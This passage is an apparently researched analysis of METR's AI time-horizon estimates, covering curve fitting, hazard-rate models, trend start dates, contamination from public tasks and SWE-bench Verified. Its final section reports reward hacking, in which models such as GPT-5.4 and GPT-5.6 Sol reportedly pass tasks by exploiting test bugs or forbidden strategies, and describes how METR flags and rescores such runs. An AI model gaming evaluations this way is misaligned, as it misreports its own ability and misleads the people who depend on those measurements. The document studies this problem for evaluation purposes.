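Two researchers who work on METR's estimates disputed this. Kwa replied that METR's method is already closer to the marginal definition, because METR fits the curve to all the tasks at each length, and their varying difficulty flattens the slope. Alexander Barry, a statistician, had built a similar model and got 80 percent horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent leading models. Barry suspected that Moss's marginal horizons were so short because Moss had included tasks with guessed human times, and errors in the guesses look like real differences in difficulty.

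Moss accepted that METR's figures are not typical horizons but doubted that they are marginal horizons. Kwa and Barry's explanation makes a tenfold error unlikely, though the true marginal horizon is still uncertain. The dispute is mainly about how long the horizons are. If task difficulty varies by the same amount at every task length, both kinds of horizon double at the same rate.

### Half-lives and falling hazard rates

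The success curve describes how pass rates fall as tasks get longer, but doesn't explain why. Oxford researcher Toby Ord proposed a mechanism in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, counted in the minutes a human would need. A constant chance of failure, or hazard rate, gives the agent a half-life, and doubling a task's length squares the agent's chance of success. An agent with a half-life of one hour would pass half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

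One reason to expect this pattern is that a long task may be a chain of steps, and failing any one of them can ruin the result. An agent with a 50 percent chance of completing Monday's work and the same chance of completing Tuesday's has a 25 percent chance of completing the two-day task.

In this model the ratio between any two horizons is fixed:

h(p) = h50 × ln p / ln 0.5

In Ord's model, the 80 percent horizon is 0.32 times the 50 percent horizon, the 90 percent horizon about a seventh and the 99 percent horizon about a seventieth. If the hazard rate halves every seven months as newer agents are released, the horizons at all thresholds double in the same time. This would explain why Kwa and colleagues found nearly identical doubling times at 50 and 80 percent success.

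Ord drew these curves over METR's results for six agents. They fitted about as well as METR's own curves, better for some agents and worse for others, with one adjustable number instead of two. METR's human baseliners didn't follow the pattern. Their success rate was about 50 percent at 1.5 hours and still more than 20 percent at 12 hours. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so a constant hazard would give a success rate of less than half a percent. (Ord's essay gives 6.25 percent, which understates the discrepancy.) People may be better at recovering from mistakes, but Ord noted that pooling people of different ability would also produce a slower decline.

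In February 2026 Ord gave up the constant hazard. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits a reanalysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long things survive:

p = exp(−(λt)^κ)

The number λ sets the overall hazard, and κ determines how the hazard changes during the task. The hazard is constant if κ is 1, but if κ is below 1, an agent that gets through the early part of a task becomes less likely to fail in each further minute. Hamilton found κ below 1 for every AI model, with most values near 0.6, and about 0.37 for people.

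A falling hazard can mean that agents recover from mistakes, but it also appears if some tasks are riskier per minute than others. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and ten hours on the rest. It passes 72 percent of one-hour tasks and 56 percent of two-hour tasks. A constant hazard that matched the one-hour result would give 51 percent for the two-hour tasks. On most tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 either passed every run or failed every run, so differences between tasks probably account for much of the effect.

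In Hamilton's Weibull fits, the ratio between the 50 and 80 percent horizons depends only on κ. Ord reports that κ changed little as models improved, while λ fell, which implies similar doubling times at every threshold. Ord was puzzled that Opus 4.5 had a κ similar to other models', because its long 50 percent horizon and ordinary 80 percent horizon should have produced an unusually low one. Ord suspects noise, since there is little data on any one model.

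### How far the curves part at 99 percent

Hamilton's Weibull curve clearly fits better than a constant hazard, but Ord reports that METR's curve fits slightly better still. In METR's tests on task families left out of the fitting, the two curves' predictions were about equally accurate. Both curves have two adjustable numbers for each AI model, so neither is simpler.

METR's curve and the Weibull curve agree where there are many mixed results and disagree at high success rates. The table shows what each implies for a model with a 50 percent horizon of ten hours, using a slope of 0.6 per doubling for METR's curve and a κ of 0.6 for the Weibull.

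| Success rate | Constant hazard | METR's curve | Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 10 hours | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 80 percent | 3 hours 13 minutes | 2 hours | 1 hour 31 minutes |
| 90 percent | 1 hour 31 minutes | 47 minutes | 26 minutes |
| 99 percent | 9 minutes | 3 minutes | 31 seconds |

The longest estimate is about twice the shortest at 80 percent success and about 17 times the shortest at 99 percent. The Weibull and METR's curve differ sixfold at 99 percent in this example, and Ord puts the difference at a factor of 20 for the curves Hamilton fitted. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because it seems more plausible in advance, but thinks the more important lesson is that the 99 percent horizon is deeply uncertain.

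### Why METR leads with 50 percent

METR chose 50 percent as its main threshold because it is the easiest to estimate robustly. The 80 percent horizon is harder to estimate mainly because it depends more on the shape of the curve. In METR's tests, reasonable alternative curves lowered recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 35 percent and raised their 80 percent horizons by up to 100 percent. For model J, the standard formula puts the uncertainty from chance in the choice of tasks at about a factor of two either way at both thresholds.

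Both problems become severe at 99 percent. Model J's 99 percent horizon is about 40 seconds, with an interval from 6 seconds to more than 4 minutes, even if the curve has the right shape. To measure the horizon without relying on the curve, METR would need tasks short enough for a model to pass nearly all of them. A model that passes all of n unrelated tasks could still have a failure rate of up to about 3/n, at 95 percent confidence. Demonstrating 99 percent reliability at one task length would therefore take about 300 tasks, more than TH1.1 contains.

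Those tasks would also need almost perfect scoring. If 2 percent of them were broken, no model could score above 98 percent, so no model would seem to have a 99 percent horizon. METR adds that very short tasks are harder to design and that reliable human times for them are harder to get.

### The case for a higher threshold

A 50 percent success threshold is a poor guide to how useful AI is for work that nobody checks. Ord notes that many tasks require success rates of 80 or 99 percent, and some need 99.9999 percent. Epoch AI argues that the required reliability strongly affects how long a task AI can handle. Failures also compound when an agent works unattended. If an agent must complete ten tasks in a row and has an independent 80 percent chance of success on each, it completes all ten 11 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent of the time if its chance on each task is 99 percent.

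An agent with a lower success rate can still be useful when someone can check its work quickly. Suppose a task takes a person two hours and checking an agent's attempt takes ten minutes. At 50 percent success, letting the agent try first takes 70 minutes of the person's time on average, including time spent redoing failed attempts. At 80 percent, it takes 34 minutes. If checking took an hour, the 50 percent agent would save no time.

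When results are easy to check, an agent can also make repeated attempts, but these help less than one might expect from a 50 percent success rate. If attempts were independent, a second try would raise the chance of at least one success from 50 to 75 percent. But suppose an agent always passes a third of the tasks, always fails another third and has an even chance on the rest, roughly as GPT-5 did near its horizon. A second try then raises the success rate only to 58 percent, and no number of tries can raise it above 67 percent.

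An 80 percent horizon is more useful than a 50 percent horizon to an employer deciding whether to leave an agent to work alone, although 80 percent success is still too low for many jobs. The 50 percent horizon has an advantage for measuring the speed of progress because it depends less on the fitted slope. Publishing both shows whether the gap between them is changing.

### The same doubling time, a later date

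Even if horizons at all success thresholds double at the same rate, the horizon at a higher threshold is forecast to reach a given task length later. The delay is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings between the two horizons. Ord assumes a constant hazard and a seven-month doubling time, and calculates that the 80 percent horizon reaches any given length about a year after the 50 percent horizon. The delay is about two years at 90 percent and four at 99 percent. Each additional nine, such as going from 99 to 99.9 percent, adds about two years.

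Faster growth shortens these delays. With TH1.1's doubling time of 4.3 months, the delay for 80 percent success is 7 months if the hazard is constant, 10 months if the 80 percent horizon is a fifth of the 50 percent horizon, and 14 months if it is a tenth.

Opus 4.6's time horizon would have to double 3.8 times at 50 percent success, and 7.2 times at 80 percent, to reach a working month of 167 hours. At 4.3 months per doubling, the 50 percent horizon would get there in June 2027 and the 80 percent horizon in September 2028. If 80 percent horizons instead double every 5.4 months, as the comparison with Claude 3.7 Sonnet implies, the 80 percent date moves to about May 2029, and the gap between the two dates grows from 15 months to about 23.

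The definition of 80 percent also makes a large difference to Moss's forecasts for month-long tasks. With steady exponential growth, the typical 80 percent horizon reaches that length 5 months after the 50 percent horizon does, and the marginal 80 percent horizon reaches it 25 months after. If growth accelerates along a quadratic curve, the delays are 3 and 14 months.

Forecasters have to compare results with predictions at the same threshold. When GPT-5 came out with an 80 percent horizon of 25 minutes, a commenter replying to tdo called this strong evidence against one of the growth curves in *AI 2027*, a scenario published that April. That curve reached four hours at the end of 2025. By then, the leading 50 percent horizon on TH1 had passed four hours, but the best 80 percent horizon was still about half an hour.

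## How much depends on the fitted curve and on the models and years included?

After settling the tasks and human times, an analyst still has to choose the shape of each model's success curve and which models to include in the trend line. The curve's shape mainly affects the horizons of the newest models. Which models are included can matter more. On TH1.1, the doubling time is 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

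### A curve that was too flat

On March 3, 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted success curves. Its program included regularization, a penalty that keeps a fit from producing extreme values. Instead of choosing the curve that made the observed passes and failures most likely, the program maximized

C × (weighted log-likelihood) − β²

with C set to 10. The β² term rewarded flatter curves, and METR later found no good reason for it. The corrected program sets C to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible.

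Flattening a curve tends to turn it around the middle of the data, which moves strong and weak models' horizons in opposite directions. For example, if a strong model passes 90 percent of half-hour tasks and a weak one passes 10 percent, flattening their curves while holding those rates fixed lengthens the strong model's horizon and shortens the weak one's.

| Slope per doubling | Weak model's 50 percent horizon | Strong model's 50 percent horizon | Doublings between them |
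|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2.4 minutes | 6 hours 20 minutes | 7.3 |
| 0.55 | 1.9 minutes | 8 hours | 8.0 |

The flatter curves add 0.7 doublings to the gap, which would make the doubling time about 8 percent too short.

In METR's data, the correction cut recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 20 percent and changed earlier models' horizons less. It probably explains why METR's Joel Becker remembered Claude Opus 4.6's horizon as about 14.5 hours, while METR now puts it at 12. If the correction left GPT-4's horizon at 4 minutes, the doubling time between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6 rises from 4.5 to 4.7 months.

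### Failures on easy tasks

Even without the penalty, METR's curves may be too flat, because models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial for them. The standard curve predicts nearly 100 percent success on very short tasks, so it barely allows for such failures. If a curve predicts 99.9 percent success on tasks that a model actually passes 90 percent of the time, its average log score is 0.69, about the same as if it had predicted 50 percent. The fitting program avoids this by flattening the whole curve, which lengthens a strong model's 50 percent horizon and shortens its 80 percent horizon.

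METR changed every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a pass and refitted Opus 4.6's curve. Although this improved the model's record, its 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80 percent horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours. No other model's 50 percent horizon fell substantially. Opus 4.6's horizon is the closest to the length of the longest tasks in the suite. Because the suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours to constrain the far side of the curve, the model's results on easy tasks have more influence on where the curve crosses 50 percent.

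### Eleven other ways to fit the same results

METR tried eleven alternatives, most of them meant to limit the influence of these failures:

- **A shared slope.** Nguyen and Fithian later used this version as their baseline.
- **Room for careless errors.** One version caps the chance of success at 99.5 percent, and another also allows for the similarity of repeated runs. A Cauchy curve approaches 100 percent much more slowly than the standard curve, and METR also tried the Weibull curve.
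- **A gentler penalty.** Two versions minimize squared errors, so a confident wrong prediction costs less.
- **No fixed formula.** Four methods follow the data more closely: a local regression, a spline, an isotonic fit (which requires only that success never rise with task length) and a rolling average over tasks within a factor of two in length.

Across the reasonable methods, Opus 4.6's horizon varied about 1.5-fold at 50 percent success and twofold at 80 percent. Other models' horizons generally varied less. The table gives results for four curves. The last three results are approximate because they come from undoing the noise corrections that METR published.

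| Curve | 50 percent horizon | 80 percent horizon | 50 percent horizon, private tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12 hours | 70 minutes | 7.2 hours |
| Capped at 99.5 percent | 11.2 hours | 77 minutes | 7.0 hours |
| Weibull | 11.2 hours | 68 minutes | 7.5 hours |
| Shared slope | 8.4 hours | 96 minutes | 5.8 hours |

Two defensible choices, fitting a shared slope and using only private tasks, together halve the 12-hour figure. Other choices matter much less. Dropping the SWAA tasks or the family weights changed horizons by less than 10 percent.

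To compare the curves, METR left out one task family at a time, refitted each model's curve and predicted its results on the missing family. The shared slope had the best squared error and log score. The local regression, the Weibull curve and most versions of the standard curve scored about the same as one another. These included the original version with the mistaken penalty, so this test could not have exposed the mistake. The test also averages over tasks of every length, while the curves differ most for the strongest models on the longest tasks.

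The shared slope necessarily gives every success threshold the same doubling time. It changes the 50 percent trend only slightly, lengthening the doubling time between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6 from 4.7 to 5.0 months.

### Where the line starts

The starting year has a much larger effect. METR fitted its trends to frontier models, meaning those that set a new record when released. It counts 17 of these on TH1 and 11 on TH1.1. The other counts below come from adding or removing the older models.

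| Suite | First year | Frontier models | Doubling time | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TH1 | 2019 | 17 | 196 days | 162–223 days |
| TH1 | 2023 | 14 | 165 days | 129–211 days |
| TH1 | 2024 | about 12 | 109 days | Not published |
| Hybrid of TH1 and TH1.1 | 2019 | 14 | 196 days | Not published |
| TH1.1 | 2023 | 11 | 131 days | 107–161 days |
| TH1.1 | 2024 | about 9 | 89 days | Not published |

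The intervals do not allow for the chance that developers might have released a different set of models.

Starting the fit in 2024 gives such a short doubling time because 2024 comes just after a lull. On TH1.1, the horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to only about 5 minutes for GPT-4o in May 2024, half a doubling in 14 months. Over the next nine months it doubled 3.6 times, reaching 60 minutes with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the nine months after that, it doubled every 3.7 months, reaching 320 minutes with Claude Opus 4.5. A line fitted from 2023 includes the lull as well as the faster growth, so its doubling time is longer.

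A rough calculation can supply the missing interval for the trend since 2024. A line fitted through GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 gives a doubling time of 2.9 months, the same as METR's 89 days. The scatter of those five models around the line implies a 95 percent interval of about 2.2 to 4.3 months, even if each model's time horizon was measured exactly. The upper end equals the doubling time since 2023.

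Estimates of the doubling time for a single year are even less stable. Kwa and colleagues' estimates for 2024 models ranged from about three months to nearly five, depending on the tasks. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025 up to August.

### Which models count, and the last point on the line

Fitting the line only to record-setting models has little effect on the doubling time in METR's published data. A line through the ten record-setting models with listed TH1 horizons, from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, gives a doubling time of 5.5 months. Adding Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which did not set records, gives 5.6 months. Adding many small or openly downloadable models could change the result more, but the line would then describe typical releases instead of the best available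 AI.

Record horizons tend to be too long, because a model can set a record through a lucky measurement. If four equally able models came out together, and each measured horizon had an independent error of half a doubling, the longest would on average be half a doubling too long. If a trend started with one leading developer and ended with four, seven real doublings would therefore appear as 7.5, making the estimated doubling time about 7 percent too short.

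The last model affects the fitted line more than most because it sits at the end. The next table shows how adding Opus 4.6 changes a line fitted to the TH1.1 horizons of GPT-4 (both versions), GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5. The lowest and highest values are the ends of the 95 percent interval that Cotra quotes.

| Horizon used for Opus 4.6 | Doubling time since 2023 | Doubling time since 2024 |
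|---|---|---|
| Left out | 4.3 months | 2.9 months |
| 5.3 hours | 4.4 months | 3.4 months |
| 12 hours | 4.1 months | 3.0 months |
| 66 hours | 3.6 months | 2.5 months |

Adding the new model at its central estimate barely changes either trend. Varying that estimate across its whole interval changes the doubling time since 2023 by 0.8 months. Starting the trend in 2024 instead of 2023 changes the doubling time by more than a month in every row.

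### A break in 2024, or one steady exponential?

Forecasts depend heavily on which of these trends continues. Starting from Opus 4.6, the 196-day trend reaches a horizon of one working month in early 2028, the 131-day trend in June 2027 and the 89-day trend in January 2027.

METR's first report raised the possibility of faster growth, based on only six models. After the January 2026 update, the post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* argued that the evidence had become much stronger. It estimated a recent doubling time of about 3.5 months, which means horizons grow tenfold each year, rather than about 3.3-fold at the old seven-month rate. The ECI sped up at about the same time. The post predicted that the pace would fall back in 2026 or 2027, when developers could no longer expand reinforcement learning so quickly.

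The strength of this case depends on the suite. On TH1.1, the long-run figure of 196 days lies well outside the interval for models since 2023, but on TH1 it lies inside. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes does not explain the jump after GPT-4o, because their ability scores, which are not converted to minutes, follow METR's log horizons almost exactly.

The most direct test is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which compared eight trend shapes on TH1.1 horizons from 2023 onward. It fitted each shape to the early models and used it to predict later ones, starting in January 2024 and adding one model at a time. It scored the shapes mainly by their error over the following six months. Two separate straight lines did best, one for models that write out their reasoning before answering and one for those that do not. Across the three measures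 on which Epoch AI found acceleration, the line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

The conclusion held for four ways of choosing the data, including one that fills in values between releases so that a busier release schedule doesn't look like faster progress. It is still hard to say what caused the change, because reasoning models arrived while developers were also expanding reinforcement learning and giving models more computing power to answer each question. Several steadily accelerating curves predicted nearly as well as the two lines, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. The data begin in 2023, so the test compares the recent pace only with the lull after GPT-4, not with earlier years.

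The evidence for one steady exponential comes from the longer record. METR compared three trends for models from 2019 to March 2025, and an exponential fitted much better than a straight line in hours or a hyperbola, which speeds up until it reaches infinity at a fixed date. The comparison leaves out most of the fast growth of 2025. METR also rejects an S-shaped trend that levels off, because horizons show no sign of slowing and small changes in the data would move the predicted ceiling enormously. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt judged that progress that year had been only somewhat faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps despite much more reinforcement learning.

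Moss's reanalysis, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four curves to the TH1.1 results: a steady exponential, two that can accelerate and one that levels off. All four fitted about equally well but gave very different forecasts, so the reanalysis doesn't firmly support either side.

| Trend in log horizon | 50 percent horizon reaches one month | 95 percent interval | Reaches 125 years |
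|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line (steady exponential) | September 2028 | March 2028 – May 2029 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | May 2027 – January 2029 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | March 2027 – October 2028 | December 2029 |

The curve that levels off almost never reaches either length. The straight line gives a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95 percent interval of 3.7 to 5.1 months. The power law could have shown progress speeding up or slowing down, and the data did not support a slowdown.

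Moss and Epoch AI reached different conclusions partly because they used different tests. Moss measured how well a statistical model predicts individual results left out of the fit. Those can mostly be predicted from the same AI system's other results, whatever the shape of the trend. Epoch AI's test involves predicting the results of AI models that have not come out yet, which depends much more on the trend. Moss did not try a line with a break, although a line that broke around the time of o1 looked better by eye. When Moss added the older models, the data showed a kink that no single smooth curve fit well.

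Growth since 2024 has therefore been faster than the average since 2019, but how much faster depends on the suite. The data do not show whether the pace changed once or is still increasing.

### Is the exponential built into the method?

*How to game the METR plot* argues that the exponential trend may follow almost automatically from the logistic curve. It found the same trend when it calculated horizons from each model's overall accuracy and the lengths of the tasks, with the curve's slope fixed at 0.7 and no information about which tasks the model had passed.

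The spacing of METR's tasks partly explains why the measured time horizon grows exponentially. The tasks are spread roughly evenly over the logarithm of length. In a suite with ten tasks per doubling of length, every ten extra passes would about double the horizon, except near the ends of the range. If newer models passed 20 more tasks each year, the horizon would double every six months. But the method doesn't guarantee that the yearly gains stay constant. If they were 20, 10 and 5, the doubling time would lengthen from 6 months to 12 and then 24.

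Nguyen and Fithian point out that the horizons are fitted without release dates, so the growth in horizons over time is an empirical finding. The method can also show a stall, as it did between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

Commenters on the post tested whether the trend depends on the logistic curve. A METR employee replaced the curve with a crude straight line in log time and still found exponential growth, though with huge error bars. Another commenter estimated success rates only from tasks of similar length and listed every length at which the rate could plausibly be 50 percent. This widened the intervals but gave a similar trend. The post's author then leaned toward the view that the choice of curve does not matter.

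The author also suspected that success falls steadily with log task length only because of the very short SWAA tasks. A commenter found that without them, average success fell by 7.6 percentage points per doubling of task length instead of 7.2, but the share of variance explained dropped from 83 to 51 percent. A METR researcher replied that a narrower range of lengths always lowers that share, even when the relationship is real.

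The method supplies the unit in which progress is measured. One commenter noted that o3, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 scored about 66, 70 and 75 percent on METR's tasks, while the time horizon roughly tripled from o3 to Opus 4.5. A chart of the scores would show a gain of nine points, and it would have to flatten as models approached 100 percent, however fast they were improving.

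## Do contamination and cheating distort the trend?

Every estimate so far treats a recorded pass as proof that the model can do the task. A pass can be misleading if the model saw the task in training or got a passing score without doing the work. Such passes make a model's estimated horizon too long. They also make the estimated doubling time too short if they are more common among newer models.

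Contamination means a model's training data included the test tasks, their solutions or near copies. It can happen by accident, because developers train models on much of the public internet. A contaminated model may recall an answer it could not have worked out.

Training on similar tasks has a different effect, because the model actually learns to do them. If a developer trains a model on thousands of security puzzles, its passes on METR's security puzzles are real, but its horizon overstates how well it would do on other work. *How to game the METR plot* warned about this kind of training.

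Reward hacking is getting a passing score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. It happens during the test, so keeping the tasks secret doesn't prevent it.

Misleading passes don't change the measured doubling time if they lengthen every model's horizon by the same factor, but they shorten it if they mainly help newer models. Between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the recorded horizon doubled 7.5 times, or once every 4.7 months. If misleading passes had inflated Opus 4.6's horizon by 50 percent and left GPT-4's unchanged, Opus 4.6's real horizon would be 8 hours, and the real doubling time would be 5.1 months.

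*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* gives a reason to expect contamination to increase over time. Test tasks tend to accumulate in training data, and no model can have trained on a task written after its training ended. The contributor's task dates from April 2024. Horizons began to grow faster soon afterwards, so the contributor suggested that contamination may explain the faster growth.

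### Leaving out the public tasks

METR keeps most of its tasks private. For 34 of the 228 tasks in TH1.1, both the task and its solution are publicly available, along with a request not to train on them.

| Collection | Tasks in TH1.1 | Public tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 66 | 1 |
| HCAST | 157 | 28 |
| RE-Bench | 5 | 5 |

Testing a model could also leak the private tasks, since the company running the model receives them. For openly downloadable models, METR uses only hosting companies that agree not to store the data.

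If models had memorized many of the public tasks, their horizons should fall when those tasks are left out. In March 2026, METR found that leaving them out changed most 50 percent horizons by only 5 to 10 percent, some up and some down. A 10 percent change is 0.14 doublings, which hardly matters over a trend of 7.5 doublings and can't explain the rise from 5 minutes for GPT-4o to 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in nine months.

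The 80 percent horizons changed more, and for most recent models they fell. Slight contamination could cause this, but so could public tasks that are easy for their length.

Claude Opus 4.6 was the exception at the 50 percent success threshold, where its time horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, had a horizon of about six hours. If GPT-5.2's horizon stays about the same, Opus 4.6's lead shrinks from twofold to roughly 20 percent.

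Using the private-only figure for Opus 4.6 changes the trend much less than it changes that model's horizon. In a line through the eight TH1.1 horizons used in the previous section, replacing the model's 12 hours with the private-only figure lengthens the doubling time since 2023 from 4.1 to 4.3 months, and the one since 2024 from 3.0 to 3.2 months.

To find the cause of the drop, METR compared Opus 4.6 with its predecessor, Opus 4.5. The older model had already passed 28 of the 34 public tasks on every run, so Opus 4.6 could improve on only six.

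| Public task | Collection | Opus 4.5 success rate | Opus 4.6 success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local research | HCAST | 0% | 0% |
| Finding a formula that fits data | HCAST | 0% | 83% |
| Training a small chat model | RE-Bench | 0% | 100% |
| Solving contest problems in the language Rust | RE-Bench | 25% | 100% |
| Working out a small scaling law | RE-Bench | 25% | 86% |
| Repairing part of a language model | RE-Bench | 50% | 100% |

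On the four RE-Bench tasks, the average success rate rose from 25 to 97 percent. Each RE-Bench task counts as eight hours long, so a few of them can greatly change a strong model's horizon.

When METR asked about these results, Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the suite's public tasks. METR also notes that RE-Bench mostly tests optimization (making something run faster or score higher), and that Opus 4.6 did particularly well on other optimization tasks in Anthropic's own tests. METR thinks the high scores appear legitimate and suspects the drop mainly reflects how noisy a horizon is when it depends on so few tasks.

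Chance alone is a weak explanation. A model with a horizon of 7 hours 11 minutes should pass about half of all eight-hour tasks, so it would pass four unrelated ones only about 6 percent of the time. But these four tasks require similar skills, which makes passing all four more likely. METR also checked many models, so one of them was likely to show an unusual result somewhere. Real skill at optimization, with some luck, could therefore explain the results, but so could memorized solutions.

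### Telling memory from skill

All the RE-Bench tasks are both public and focused on optimization, so the existing results can't separate the effects of these two features. Analysts need private optimization tasks of similar length for comparison. They could then test for differential item functioning (DIF), where models of equal overall ability have different chances of passing the same task.

The analysis would estimate each model's ability from private tasks only, since memorized solutions could inflate an estimate that included public ones. It would then pair models of equal ability, one trained before METR published the public tasks and one trained afterwards. Suppose the later models pass 90 percent of the public optimization tasks and the earlier ones pass 50 percent. If the later models have the same advantage on private optimization tasks, they are probably just better at optimization.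 If they have no advantage on the private ones, they probably benefited from the publication of the public tasks.

This test would not detect an advantage from training on similar tasks, because such training would help with public and private optimization tasks alike. To detect it, researchers would have to compare optimization tasks with other work. They would also need more than five public optimization tasks and several independent developers. Otherwise, one developer's choice of training material could look like an effect of publication.

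### A trend from private tasks only

The HCAST contributor tried a stricter filter in 2025. METR sorts HCAST tasks into four levels of privacy. At the most private level, only METR has seen the task. At the second, the problem is public but the solution is not. At the third, both are public, and at the fourth, the public solution also looks easy to memorize. The contributor repeated METR's TH1 analysis with only the most private HCAST tasks, and the forecast date for a one-month horizon moved from before 2030 to mid-2039.

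METR researchers replied that this filter discarded nearly all of the study's statistical power. It left 32 of the 170 tasks, which made the error bars about √(170/32), or 2.3, times as wide. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 passed none of those 32 tasks, so the contributor had to drop these models. The trend then covered two years instead of six, which made the error bars another three times as wide, or about seven times as wide in total.

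The filter had also removed the SWAA tasks, although METR wrote them itself and has kept nearly all of them private. After putting them back, the contributor got mid-2030 for the full trend, about half a year later than with all the tasks. For the trend since GPT-4o, the contributor got mid-2029, about two years later than with all the tasks.

The contributor gave only forecast dates, but a METR author reran the analysis with the private tasks and SWAA and got a doubling time of roughly eight months, versus seven for the whole suite. This agrees with the contributor's half-year delay. The best horizon in early 2025 was about an hour, 7.4 doublings short of a 167-hour working month, so an extra month per doubling delays the forecast by about seven months.

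Contamination would produce a difference in this direction, but the error bars are far too wide to show that contamination caused it. When the METR author left out SWAA and RE-Bench and used only the 2024 and 2025 trend, the forecast's 80 percent interval ran from early 2026 to mid-2047. For private tasks under an hour, the author found it hard to tell whether longer tasks were more difficult for AI at all.

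The privacy labels are uncertain. The contributor points out that a task's writer could have reused its ideas elsewhere, or someone else could have published a very similar problem, without METR finding out. Fewer tasks may therefore be private than are labeled private.

### What remains of the SWE-bench Verified estimate

SWE-bench Verified was more exposed to contamination because its bug fixes all come from public open-source projects. It also produced one of the fastest published growth rates. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues used annotators' estimates of how long the tasks take humans and found that time horizons on the benchmark doubled about every 70 days, roughly twice as fast as on METR's own tasks.

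According to Epoch AI, OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

Contamination and cheating can distort estimates of growth in opposite directions. Suppose all the tasks in a benchmark take people the same amount of time, and success curves have a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length. One model scores 45 percent, and another scores 81 percent a year later. The doubling time calculated from these scores depends on how much contamination or cheating affected each one.

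| Explanation of the scores | Real doublings in a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Both scores are accurate | 2.75 | 4.4 months |
| A tenth of the tasks reject every correct solution | 3.66 | 3.3 months |
| The newer model had memorized a fifth of the solutions | 2.28 | 5.3 months |

In the second row, the models solved 50 and 90 percent of the tasks that were possible to pass. Faulty tests hid more of the stronger model's ability, so growth looked slower than it was. In the third row, the newer model solved only 76 percent of the tasks it hadn't memorized, so growth looked faster than it was.

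The two faults can also combine. If a test rejects correct solutions but accepts the project's original fix, a model that has memorized that fix can pass where a more capable model fails, so part of the benchmark rewards memory over skill.

The 70-day doubling time is therefore no longer good evidence about the pace of progress. The human times were already a serious problem. Correcting them using METR's six timed fixes would lengthen the doubling time to roughly 170 days and remove the apparent difference from METR's own suite. Contamination could lengthen it further, while faulty tests could shorten it.

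OpenAI's criticism came almost a year after the estimate, and models may have seen more of the problems by then. The criticism can't show how much the models in the 2025 analysis had memorized, so there is no sound way to correct the estimate. The results still show that models got much better at passing this benchmark, but not how quickly their time horizons grew.

The problem also affects the six-month doubling time from BRIDGE, which relies on SWE-bench Verified to estimate newer models' time horizons. If newer models had memorized more of the fixes, BRIDGE would overestimate their horizons and underestimate the doubling time.

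### How METR rescores runs that cheat

METR counts a run as cheating if the model improves its result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or by using a strategy the task forbids. A full evaluation now produces about 1,000 runs, with six attempts at each task. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and staff flag others by hand. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide whether to change the scores. Under its standard rule, METR scores cheating runs as failures.

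Counting a cheating run as a failure is strict, because the model might have been able to do the task honestly. An analyst could instead drop the run or count it as a pass. Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times, with two honest passes, two honest failures and six runs in which it cheats. Its success rate is 20 percent if the cheating runs count as failures, 50 percent if the analyst drops them, and 80 percent if they count as passes.

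With a slope of 0.6 per doubling, each of these steps corresponds to 2.3 doublings of task length. If the model behaved this way on tasks of every length, accepting the passes would make its horizon about 25 times as long as under the strict rule.

Dropping the runs where a model cheated assumes that, without cheating, it would have done as well in those runs as in the others. If it cheats mostly when it is stuck, dropping them removes likely failures and makes the estimated horizon too long.

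In 2026, the choice of rule began to make a large difference to published results. Smith reports in *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code* that GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model METR added to its chart in April, had a 50 percent horizon of about 5.7 hours under the strict rule and about 13 hours if cheating runs counted as passes. The article is AI-generated and relies on results shared by an observer, so its figures are less reliable than METR's own.

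If they are right, the scoring rule also determined whether GPT-5.4 beat the 12 hours that Opus 4.6 had already reached. METR fits its trends only to models that set records, so accepting the passes would have added a point for GPT-5.4, which the strict rule left out.

The difference was far larger for GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, which METR (2026) evaluated before its release in June. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. The last column of the table gives the doubling time from GPT-4's 4 minutes in March 2023 to each estimate for Sol, with the date of METR's report, June 26, as the end point.

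| Treatment of cheating runs | 50 percent horizon | 95 percent interval | Doubling time since GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 5.3 months |
| Drop | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 3.9 months |
| Count as passes | Over 270 hours | Not given | Under 3.3 months |

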